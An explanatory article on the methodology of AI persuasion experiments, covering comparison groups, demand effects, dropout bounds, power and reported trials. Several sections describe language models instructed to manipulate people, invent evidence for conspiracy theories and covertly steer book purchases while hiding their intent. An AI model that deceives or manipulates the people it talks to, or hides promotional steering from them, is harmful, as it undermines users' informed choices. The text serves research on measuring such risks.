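# Measuring AI influence on people in controlled experiments: separating the model's ability from the person's susceptibility

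## What does a persuasion experiment measure?

A persuasion experiment measures how much a conversation or a message changes what people believe or do. Psychologists and political scientists ran such experiments on speeches, advertisements and doorstep canvassing long before chatbots. In newer experiments, a large language model writes the message or holds the conversation, and AI developers and regulators follow the results to learn how far such a model could move voters, patients or investors. The results are usually quoted as a single figure, the number of points by which a model shifted opinion. That figure depends on the model, the people who talked to it, the topic and the setting, and much of the field's methodological work is about separating these contributions.

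### The basic trial

Many recent trials follow the same layout. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used it with 4,055 people and ten British policy proposals. Each participant (the person whose belief or action the researchers measure, also called the "persuadee" or "target") first rated their agreement with one proposal from 0 to 100 on three items, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned each participant a chat partner. Some got a persuader, an AI model or a human who tried to change their mind. Others got an active control, a chat with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive chats lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, all participants answered the same three items again.

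The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for people's initial ratings. Researchers report it in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the 0 to 100 scale. In these trials, elite competitive debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 pp more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 pp more than the debaters did.

A persuasion experiment needs a comparison group because a change in people's ratings after a chat may not come entirely from the chat. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial on telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. On a scale from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 100 ("strongly support"), the average rating rose from about 50 before the chat to about 61 after it. Some of a rise like that could occur because people think harder about a policy after being asked about it, or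 because they guess what the researchers hope to see. A comparison group answers the same questions twice, so subtracting its change from the chat group's change removes any shift caused by the questioning. Choosing the comparison is harder, because each choice changes what the result means.

The first rating is still useful. People's views differ widely before anyone talks to them, and by adjusting for those differences, researchers can detect an effect with a smaller sample. The rating also lets them look at supporters and opponents separately. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured. If participants could pick their own chat partner, the people who chose a chatbot might be the easiest to persuade, or the hardest.

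Researchers can randomise several things at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomised the political issue, the language model, whether the participant had a dialogue or read a fixed message, whether the model used personal data about the participant, and which of eight rhetorical strategies it followed. The outcome can also be a behaviour instead of an opinion. One study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to charity.

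### Persuasion, manipulation and what to measure about them

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the field, Jones and Bergen (2024) note that some authors use "persuasion" only for fair argument. Jones and Bergen prefer a wider definition, which covers any attempt to change a person's belief or action through communication, partly because a person or model instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix fair and unfair means. This definition excludes coercion, because the person must be able, at least in principle, to resist.

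*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the experiments, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to push someone in a specified direction, and judges its success by what happens to that person. An attempt seems to require an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have one. Most trials can use the definition without settling that question, because the researchers write the goal into the model's instructions.

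Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around or weakening the person's reasoning. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) looked for tactics such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can inspect. The border between the two is not sharp, and Jones and Bergen note that the selective use of facts could fall on either side. A rating scale can't distinguish them, because a ten-point change looks the same whether it came from good evidence or fear. This is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, even though they were studying manipulation.

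Researchers use three further terms for what they try to measure. *Capability*, or efficacy, is how much a persuader changes beliefs or actions in a stated population and setting, relative to a stated comparison. *Propensity* is how often a model tries to persuade or uses manipulative tactics, whether or not it succeeds. *Susceptibility* is how much a given kind of attempt changes a given person's beliefs or actions.

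Capability and propensity are easy to confuse, because a model that does not try to persuade gets the same low score as one that tries and fails. This problem appears in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), which compares automated tests that use software in place of a human audience. In one test, each model was told to argue for a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol instead corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the fifteen models. Akbulut and colleagues found that frequent manipulation attempts did not consistently go with successful ones, so propensity is not a reliable measure of capability either.

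Susceptibility belongs to the person, but it can change. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that an exercise in which people played the part of a language model in training made them less susceptible to persuasive AI across several scenarios. In the trials in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a random half or third of participants, depending on the study, received no warning before the chat, and the rest received one. When a warning reduces the chat's effect, the same persuader gets a lower score because its audience is less susceptible.

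### Two possible outcomes, of which one is visible

Statisticians have a precise way of saying what "the effect on a person" means. In the account that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, built on the work of Donald Rubin, every person has two potential outcomes. One is the rating they would give after the persuasive conversation, the other is the rating they would give after the comparison. The individual treatment effect is the difference between them:

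$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

Here *u* is the person, *t* is the treatment (the persuasive conversation) and *c* is the control. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person, which Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Suppose Maria rates a policy at 55, talks to the AI, and then rates it at 62. Her rating rose seven points, but the effect of the conversation could be larger, smaller or zero, because we can't observe what her second rating would have been without it. Holland explained that using the 55 in place of that missing rating assumes that her answer without the persuasion would be the same whenever someone asked for it, and that the first round doesn't influence how she responds later. These assumptions are doubtful for opinions, though they are usually safe for something like a lamp and a light switch.

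The way out is to give up on Maria and ask about the group. The average treatment effect is the mean of all the individual effects, and the mean of the differences equals the difference between the means:

$$E(Y_t - Y_c) = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$$

The right-hand side can be estimated without measuring both outcomes for any one person. The first mean comes from people who had the persuasive conversation, and the second from people who had the comparison. Random assignment allows each group to represent all the participants.

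However, very different patterns of response can produce the same average effect. A 10-point difference between the group means could mean that everyone moved 10 points, that half moved 20 points and the rest didn't move, or that half moved 30 points and the rest moved 10 points in the opposite direction.

Holland also points out that an effect is always relative to some other condition. The AI conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had an effect of about 13 pp compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, but 4.6 pp compared with an elite debater. Holland further requires a cause to be something each person could have received or not received, so a student's schooling can be a cause but the student's race or gender cannot. Similarly, researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot, but they cannot assign age or political history. A trial may well show that undecided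 people move more than committed ones, which would make prior opinion a *moderator*, a characteristic that goes with a larger or smaller effect. The trial would not show that indecision itself makes people easier to move, since undecided people may also know or care less about the issue. Researchers can assign warnings and training, however, so a trial can test their effects.

### Ten points with whom, and about what?

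The claim "Model X moves people 10 points" is therefore incomplete, because the effect can depend heavily on the topic and on people's initial views. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the most persuasive set-up in the *Levers* research could shift opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, but by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It also describes experiments around recent elections, in which chats about Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points, while the effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) adds that in the presidential study, with 2,306 US citizens, the chatbots had a stronger effect on people who initially opposed the candidate.

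A person who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 10 points, so a small change may partly reflect the limit of the scale rather than resistance to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp for people at the 75th, and they point out that those who already agreed had less room to move.

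Akbulut and colleagues tested a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It was most effective on financial choices and least effective on health. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The team suggests that the gaps between topics may have arisen because the model behaved differently, because participants were more or less receptive, or both. Another possible explanation is that the comparison group's reading material was unusually persuasive in the health study. This design cannot separate these explanations because all three factors changed with the topic.

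Differences between studies are at least as large. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders and found almost no difference on average. But about 76% of the variation in the results could not be explained by sampling noise. Model, conversation design and topic together accounted for most of the variation between studies, though this finding is only suggestive because it rests on twelve estimates.

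An invented example shows how badly a comparison across studies can go wrong. Model A moves undecided people 10 points and committed people 2. Model B moves undecided people 11 points and committed people 3, so B is better with both groups. One laboratory tests A on a panel that is 80% undecided:

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 = 8.4$$

Another laboratory tests B on a panel that is 20% undecided:

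$$0.2 \times 11 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.6$$

Anyone who reads the two reports side by side will conclude that A is nearly twice as persuasive. The full set of scores, including the two that nobody measured, looks like this:

| Panel | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% undecided | 8.4 (measured) | 9.4 |
| 20% undecided | 3.6 | 4.6 (measured) |

Model B leads by one point in each row. Moving either model from the first panel to the second lowers its score by 4.8 points, so the audience affects the score almost five times as much as the model does here. Readers can't tell this from the two published scores, even if both laboratories ran flawless randomised trials.

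Randomly assigning participants from a single panel to the two models solves this problem. On the first panel, A would then score 8.4 and B 9.4, which is the correct ranking. The *Levers* trials assigned language models this way. Hackenburg and colleagues drew the audiences for their AI and human persuaders from the same stream of arriving participants, so their 4.6 pp gap between AI and elite debaters is much firmer evidence than a gap calculated by subtracting one paper's headline figure from another's.

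Even so, the ranking holds for that panel. Suppose model C moves undecided people 8 points and committed people 6. On the first panel, C scores 7.6, which is lower than A's score. On the second, it scores 6.4, well above A's. Both results are correct because which model is more persuasive depends on the audience. Statistically separating the persuader's contribution to an effect from the audience's requires data on several persuaders tested with the same kinds of people.

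The randomised comparison also doesn't measure how susceptible any one participant is. B's 11 points among the undecided is an average, so a particular undecided person may have moved 30 points or none.

Carrying a result to another population takes an extra assumption. If a share *p* of the new population is undecided, and the effects in the two groups are known, the expected average is

$$p \times \text{effect on undecided} + (1 - p) \times \text{effect on committed}$$

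This works only if undecided people elsewhere respond as the undecided people on the panel did. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who had signed up for paid online studies, many of whom came back for several sessions. The AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, so it does not seem to depend on one kind of panel member. None of those subgroups includes people who would never sign up for such a conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that such people may respond differently.

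## What should the AI conversation be compared with?

Suppose a group of people rate a policy at 50 on average, discuss it with an AI model that argues in its favour, and then rate it at 62. The model's effect looks larger or smaller depending on which group researchers compare this one with. In the invented trial below, participants were randomly assigned to this group or one of five others, which also started at an average of 50.

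| What the other group did | Its final rating | Effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the questions twice, with no conversation | 52 | 10 |
| Chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic | 53 | 9 |
| Read a fixed text with the same arguments | 58 | 4 |
| Talked to a human persuader | 60 | 2 |
| Talked to the same model, which argued against the policy | 41 | 21 |

All five figures describe the same conversation, and all five are correct.

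Comparing the AI conversation with no conversation measures the total effect of taking part, including any effect of spending ten minutes typing to a machine. Comparing it with an unrelated chat, or active control, removes that part, because both groups spend the time with an AI. The remaining difference still combines the effect of the model's arguments with the effect of thinking about the policy for ten minutes, which would lead some people to change their minds unaided. Only a neutral chat about the same policy would remove that second effect.

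Comparing a conversation with a fixed text measures what the back-and-forth adds. The text had already moved its readers, so the 4 points in the table don't mean that the arguments were weak. One large study in the survey by Noels and colleagues found that a fixed AI-written message shifted policy attitudes by about 6 points compared with controls. Persuasive reading material in the comparison group can hide a conversation's effect, which is one possible reason for the weak health results in Google DeepMind's study. A fixed text also can't contain quite the same arguments as a conversation, because the model picks its arguments in reply to what the person has just written.

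Comparing AI with a human persuader shows whether it matters that a machine does the persuading, but the result depends on which human is chosen. The studies that Noels and colleagues surveyed compared AI with official vaccine messages, professional political consultants and ordinary opponents in live debates, and later work used elite debaters. A difference near zero could mean that both sides persuaded well or that neither persuaded anyone. Sound comparisons are also scarce. Hölbling and colleagues read 49 papers in full for their meta-analysis and excluded 38 for methodological reasons, such as having no valid comparison between AI and human messages.

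When the comparison group talks to the same model arguing the other side, the difference between the groups is the sum of two effects. In the table, the model moves people up 10 points from where they would have been without a conversation when it argues for one side, and down 11 when it argues for the other, a difference of 21 points. This is a legitimate measure, but it makes a model look about twice as powerful to readers used to active controls.

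### Why not compare people with themselves?

Part of the rise from 50 to 62 could come from regression to the mean, from asking participants the same question twice, or from their wish to please the researchers.

Regression to the mean affects studies that select people by their first answer. A rating combines a fairly stable opinion with accidents of the moment, such as mood or a careless click. Suppose that people rate a conspiracy theory at 50 on average, that two ratings by the same people correlate at 0.75, and that the ratings are equally spread out both times. Researchers recruit only people who gave it 80. Many of these people happened to be above their usual level when they answered, so their expected second rating is

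$$50 + 0.75 \times (80 - 50) = 72.5$$

The group falls 7.5 points without talking to anyone. If a debunking chat brings the group from 80 down to 68, the before-and-after change is 12 points, but the chat accounts for only 4.5 of them. The same thing happens when researchers recruit everyone and afterwards split the sample by first rating. A finding that initial opponents moved the most therefore deserves some suspicion if the study had no control group.

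Answers can also drift in an unselected group, because the first question makes people think or because they use the scale differently the second time. This drift accounts for 2 of the 12 points in the invented trial. Comparison with a control group that was selected in the same way and answers the same questions removes the effects of both drift and regression to the mean, but it does not reliably remove the effect of participants' wish to please.

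### Do participants answer to please the researcher?

A *demand effect* arises when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) split the observed difference between two groups into the true effect, plus the demand effect in the treated group, minus the demand effect in the control group. These demand effects cancel only if they are equal. They probably aren't equal in the usual persuasion trial, where the treated group talks to an AI that argues for a policy and the control group talks to an AI about something unrelated, because only the first conversation suggests which way the researchers hope opinions will move. They come closer to cancelling when the control group talks to a human who argues for the same side.

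The method that de Quidt and colleagues propose is to add pressure on purpose. Researchers tell a random part of each group that they expect high answers, and another part that they expect low ones. The method assumes that these announcements are at least as strong as the hints already present in the study, and that people mostly comply instead of rebelling. The true effect then lies between two differences:

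$$a_1^- - a_0^+ \;\le\; \text{true effect} \;\le\; a_1^+ - a_0^-$$

Here $a_1$ is the average answer in the treated group, $a_0$ is the average in the control group, and the plus or minus sign shows whether people heard that the researchers expected high or low answers.

De Quidt and colleagues tried this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and eleven standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger. When the researchers mildly announced what they expected, the "high" and "low" groups differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average (a measure of how widely answers spread). When they bluntly told participants "You will do us a favor" by giving more or less than usual, the groups differed by about 0.6. The mild announcements bounded the effect of pay on effort between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations, and the blunt ones between 0.23 and 1.21. Pay increased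 effort in both cases, but the blunt announcements left the size of the increase very uncertain.

Most of those tasks had money at stake, whereas people lose nothing by stating a false opinion. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset the hypothesis, which did not enlarge the effects. They also offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, the offer enlarged one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Mummolo and Peterson calculated that demand effects could inflate an ordinary result by two to three points, which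 would matter only for very small effects. Chatbots produced effects that small in election experiments, where they shifted support for Harris or Trump by 2 to 3 points.

These results may not fully carry over to AI conversations, because they depend partly on participants' inattention. Many participants could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays Gaurav Sood's objection that this inattention is the only reason demand effects fail to appear. Someone who has spent ten minutes replying to a chatbot has been paying attention and can usually tell which way it was arguing.

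On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the mild announcement's effect of 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points, and the blunt announcement's effect of 0.6 is 15. The larger effect exceeds the roughly 13 pp by which AI persuasion beat an unrelated chat in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. Demand is therefore a minor correction if a persuasive chat acts like the mild announcement, but a rival explanation for the result if it acts like the blunt one. Neither team tested conversations. The mild reading seems more likely, because participants learn what the chatbot is arguing for, not necessarily what the researchers hope to see. Effects that last for months also count against a mere wish to please. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand. Researchers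 could still add the mild and blunt announcements to an AI persuasion trial, which would settle the matter better than borrowing results from economic games.

### What does asking beforehand cost?

A question before the chat gives participants one more hint about the purpose of the study, and many researchers used to leave it out for that reason. They paid for this in precision. If the first and second ratings correlate at *r*, adjusting for the first rating multiplies the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, by

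$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

A correlation of 0.8 shrinks the standard error to 60% of its former size, so a trial needs 36% as many participants for the same precision.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) ran six experiments both with and without a rating before the treatment and found no significant difference in the effects. Many researchers have since cited this result to justify asking for one. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the test with 13,163 people and did find a difference. In their three experiments with separate treatment and control groups, the design that persuasion trials use, asking for a rating beforehand shrank the effect by about 21% on average and cut the standard errors by 31% to 48%. Putting more questions between the two ratings hardly mattered.

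The most likely reason is that people want to be consistent. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who could correctly report whether their answer had changed, and there was almost none among the rest. Jordan and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, because the treatment affected who reported correctly.

They recommend asking beforehand in most research, but the bargain gets worse as samples grow. Take a true effect of 10 points and a small trial with a standard error of 3. Asking beforehand reduces the standard error to 1.8 but centres the estimate on 8 instead of 10. The typical error, which combines the two, is

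$$\sqrt{2^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.7$$

This is slightly better than 3. In a trial four times as large, the standard error is 1.5 without the early question and 0.9 with it. But more participants don't reduce the bias, so the typical error with the early question is 2.2, which is worse than the 1.5 without it. AI persuasion trials now recruit thousands of people, so trials that ask the question beforehand may somewhat understate the AI's effect, if conversations behave like the short texts and reworded questions that Jordan and colleagues used. A ranking of two models is affected less, because both scores should shrink by a similar proportion.

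### When people leave before the end

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they may not stay alike if people quit. Suppose each group of 100 contains 20 firm opponents who rate a policy at 20 and 80 others who rate it at 60, for an average of 52. The AI persuades nobody but annoys the opponents, and all 20 quit. The 80 who remain average 60 while the control group still averages 52, so the chat appears to have an effect of 8 points.

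A rating from before the chat exposes this particular problem, because researchers can see who left. It can't tell them how the leavers would have responded to the rest of the conversation. What researchers can do is calculate how much damage the missing answers could have done. Say each group starts with 1,000 people. In the AI group 900 finish, with an average of 62, and in the control group 950 finish, with an average of 52. The apparent effect is 10 points. To get the worst case, give every missing person in the AI group a rating of 0 and every missing person in the control group a rating of 100:

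$$(0.90 \times 62 + 0.10 \times 0) - (0.95 \times 52 + 0.05 \times 100) = 55.8 - 54.4 = 1.4$$

The opposite assumption gives 16.4. The true effect must lie between these bounds, which rule out zero but are not very informative.

Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that everyone who finished the persuasive chat would also have finished the control chat. The control group then contains 50 surplus people, who would have quit if the AI had argued with them. Because researchers can't identify these people, they calculate the effect twice, once without the control group's 50 highest ratings and once without its 50 lowest. If the highest ratings average 95 and the lowest average 5, the effect lies between 7.4 and 12.4 points. This estimate applies only to people who would finish whichever chat they were assigned.

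Equal dropout rates are reassuring but don't settle the matter. Opponents may leave one group while supporters leave the other in the same numbers.

### One model arguing both sides

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared a model arguing for a conspiracy theory, which the researchers call "bunking", with the same model arguing against it. In four experiments with 3,996 US adults, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated a one-sentence version of it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to one of the two chatbots. Participants could send up to ten messages, and the median chat lasted five to ten minutes, depending on the experiment. They then rated the theory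 again.

Studying undecided people lets researchers test both directions of argument on the same kind of person. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so if a study debunked theories for believers and promoted them to sceptics, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in effect came from the direction of the argument or the kind of person who heard it.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the research organisation FAR.AI had removed, and the second used the standard version. The fourth randomly assigned participants to one of four newer models. In all three experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The last column below is the sum of the two movements.

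| Model | Change when told to promote | Change when told to debunk | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 24.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 39.4 |

GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The main analysis included these conversations, so it measures an *intention-to-treat effect*, the effect of assigning someone to a condition whether or not the persuasion happened. GPT-5.2's result therefore reflects its propensity more than its capability.

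In the third experiment, standard GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate arguments. It then failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction, and its debunking was as effective as before. Selectively arranged true statements were still enough to mislead people.

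None of the experiments had a group that heard no persuasion, and this limits what the figures mean. Let *P* be the true effect of promotion and *D* that of debunking. Let *d* be the upward drift that would have happened without any argument, and *e* the points that people add to please, in whichever direction their chatbot argued. Then

$$\text{rise} = P + e + d \qquad \text{fall} = D + e - d$$

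$$\text{rise} + \text{fall} = P + D + 2e \qquad \text{rise} - \text{fall} = P - D + 2d$$

The total gap between the promotion and debunking groups is free of drift, including any regression to the mean that the 25-to-75 screen caused, but it counts the demand effect twice. When the sizes of the two effects are compared instead, drift counts twice, and the demand effect cancels out if it is equally strong in both directions. Costello and colleagues found no significant difference between the two directions for GPT-4o, with or without safeguards. But if belief would have drifted up by 2 points anyway, the changes of +13.7 and −12.1 in the first experiment would reflect effects of 11.7 and 14.1 points, making debunking the stronger of the two. The drift could have been measured with a control group that had an unrelated chat, as in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with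 AI* (2024), an earlier debunking study by some of the same researchers.

Although the averages were equal, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more in the first experiment, while promotion moved only 8% that far. The two conversations also differed in more than direction. Participants had picked theories that they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them, and they rated it as less collaborative than the promoting one.

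Costello and colleagues argue against demand effects by citing what participants said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the proportion who would publish a pro-conspiracy post by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and made no clear difference with Gemini. The team reasons that participants who merely wanted to please would have changed their posts as readily as their beliefs. This evidence is fair but not conclusive, because moving a slider is an easier way to please someone than promising to post a conspiracy theory under one's own name.

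Dropout after assignment was the same for both directions in every experiment. After the second rating, everyone assigned to a chatbot that promoted a theory read a disclosure that it might have used false information, then talked to a fresh model that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Demand effects are a more serious worry here because the researchers had just told people that they had probably heard false claims, and because everyone assigned to the promoting chatbot received the correction, leaving no uncorrected group for comparison.

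The team also estimated how the total gap differed between people. The estimate was 17.5 points for the quarter of people the chatbots could shift least and 39.1 points for the quarter they could shift most. People who trusted AI more had larger gaps, and frequent users of AI had smaller ones. The gap adds movement towards the conspiracy to movement away from it, so a person with a gap of 30 might move 15 points in each direction, or 25 towards the conspiracy and only 5 away.

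## How is small or unnoticed influence measured?

Influence can be subtle because its effect is small or because the person does not notice it, and either can happen without the other. A campaign advertisement usually has a small effect, although viewers know its purpose. In the shopping experiments described below, most people who talked to a sales chatbot chose a book it was promoting, yet fewer than a quarter said they had noticed any bias. Researchers need large samples to detect small effects, and measures that do not rely on self-reports to detect unnoticed ones.

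### How many people does a small effect need?

Chance differences between groups can hide a real effect. Researchers usually plan for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they assume. Call the effect *d*, measured in standard deviations, and the number of people in each group *n*. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of √(2/*n*). To count as significant at the usual 5% level, an estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar four times in five, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

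$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured an effect of 0.36 for one openly persuasive chat and 0.034 for eight weeks of covert persuasion. A new trial would need these numbers in each group to detect them:

$$\frac{15.7}{0.36^2} \approx 121 \qquad \frac{15.7}{0.034^2} \approx 13{,}600$$

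Detecting an effect about a tenth as large takes over a hundred times as many people. Adjusting for a rating taken before the chat that correlates at 0.8 with the final rating cuts the required sample to 36% of its original size, or about 44 for the larger effect and 4,900 for the smaller one. If asking for the earlier rating also shrinks the effect by a fifth, roughly as in Jordan and colleagues' experiments, the trial needs about 56% of the original sample.

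Small trials often miss small effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. Suppose the true effect is 0.034 and a trial has 121 people in each group. The standard error is about 0.13, so an estimate has to exceed 0.25 in either direction to be significant, which is more than seven times the true effect. About 6% of such trials would produce a significant result, and over a fifth of those results would point in the wrong direction. If journals published only the significant results, readers would see large effects of covert persuasion when the true effect was very small.

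### When a trial finds no effect

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with an effect that matters. An *equivalence test* assumes that the effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Researchers state in advance the smallest effect they would care about. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus and plus that value, the data exclude an effect that large in either direction. The three invented trials below all estimate an effect of 1 point, and the smallest effect of interest is 3 points.

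| Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Excludes an effect of 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −3.9 to 5.9 | No | No |
| 0.8 | −0.3 to 2.3 | No | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

Only the second and third trials support the claim that the effect is negligible, though the effect in the third is real.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, used this reasoning to test whether a model influences people without being told to. They first measured which models leaned conservative or liberal on four policy topics. Then 1,523 Americans gave their opinion on a proposal from each topic, usually after a three-minute chat with a model. In some chats the model was instructed to argue its side, and in others it discussed the topic naturally. Instructed models shifted opinions 10.6 percentage points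 more than uninstructed ones.

For the uninstructed models, the odds ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17). This ratio is the odds of taking the conservative side after talking to a conservative-leaning model divided by the odds after talking to a liberal-leaning one, so 1 means no effect. The team had registered a smallest effect of interest equivalent to a ratio of about 1.56, which the interval excludes. That threshold was lenient, because pooling instructed and uninstructed chats gave a ratio of only 1.48, an effect that Aldahoul and colleagues consider at least as large as that of professional campaign advertising. The interval's upper limit of 1.17 is therefore more informative than the fact that it fell below the threshold.

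In the same study, some participants talked to a model that presented both sides, and the team concluded from a null result that such a balanced conversation does not influence people. Compared with no conversation, the odds ratio was 1.03, with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.27. The upper end is slightly above 1.25, the registered threshold for a single group, so by that standard the result does not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

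A null result can also arise because there was no influence to detect. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which studies whether gender bias passes from an AI assistant into students' writing, describes a German-language study from 2023 that found no bias in students' writing. That study also found no significant bias in the assistant's suggestions, so it could not show whether students would have absorbed any. The newer experiment uses an assistant whose bias the researchers had verified, and compares it with a neutral assistant and with no assistant.

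### Promoting products at random

When someone picks a novel that a chatbot recommended, the choice doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced it. The reader may have wanted that sort of book anyway, and the chatbot may have recommended it for that reason. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, avoided this problem by choosing the promoted books at random.

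In two experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw and marked them "sponsored". On average, these books were neither better than the others nor better suited to the reader, so without influence people would choose one 20% of the time. A rate reliably above 20% shows influence, whether or not anyone noticed it.

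One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of these groups, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups read a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels. For another, the chatbot also had instructions to hide its intent.

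Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those named books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Redirected | Reported bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 3.0% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
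| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 8.5% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 51.5% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 44.4% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 25.9% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The "redirected" column is a calculation from the choice rates. Without promotion, 80% of people would have chosen an unsponsored book, and these are the only people whom promotion could win over. For the chatbot that had instructions to persuade but not to conceal, the share it won over is

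$$\frac{61.2 - 20}{100 - 20} = 51.5\%$$

This assumes that promotion never drove anyone away from a sponsored book. The assumption is least likely to hold for the group with labels, since some people avoid advertised products on principle. If a quarter of those who would have chosen a sponsored book by chance avoided it because of the label, the chatbot must have redirected (55.5 − 15)/80, or about 51%, of the others instead of 44%.

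Part of the influence could also come from a book's place at the top of the list. Using the neutral chatbot's 26.8% as the baseline instead of 20% removes that part and leaves 47%, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Concealment roughly halved the share of people redirected, partly because the models praised the sponsored books less and disparaged the others less.

Salvi and colleagues found that warnings and labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but this does not show that they have no effect. Persuasion fell by 5.7 points, with a confidence interval, corrected for the study's ten comparisons, from a 15.2-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. The team planned its groups of about 400 to detect differences of around 10 points. The groups with and without labels also came from separate experiments, one in January and one in February 2026, so people were not randomly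 assigned between them.

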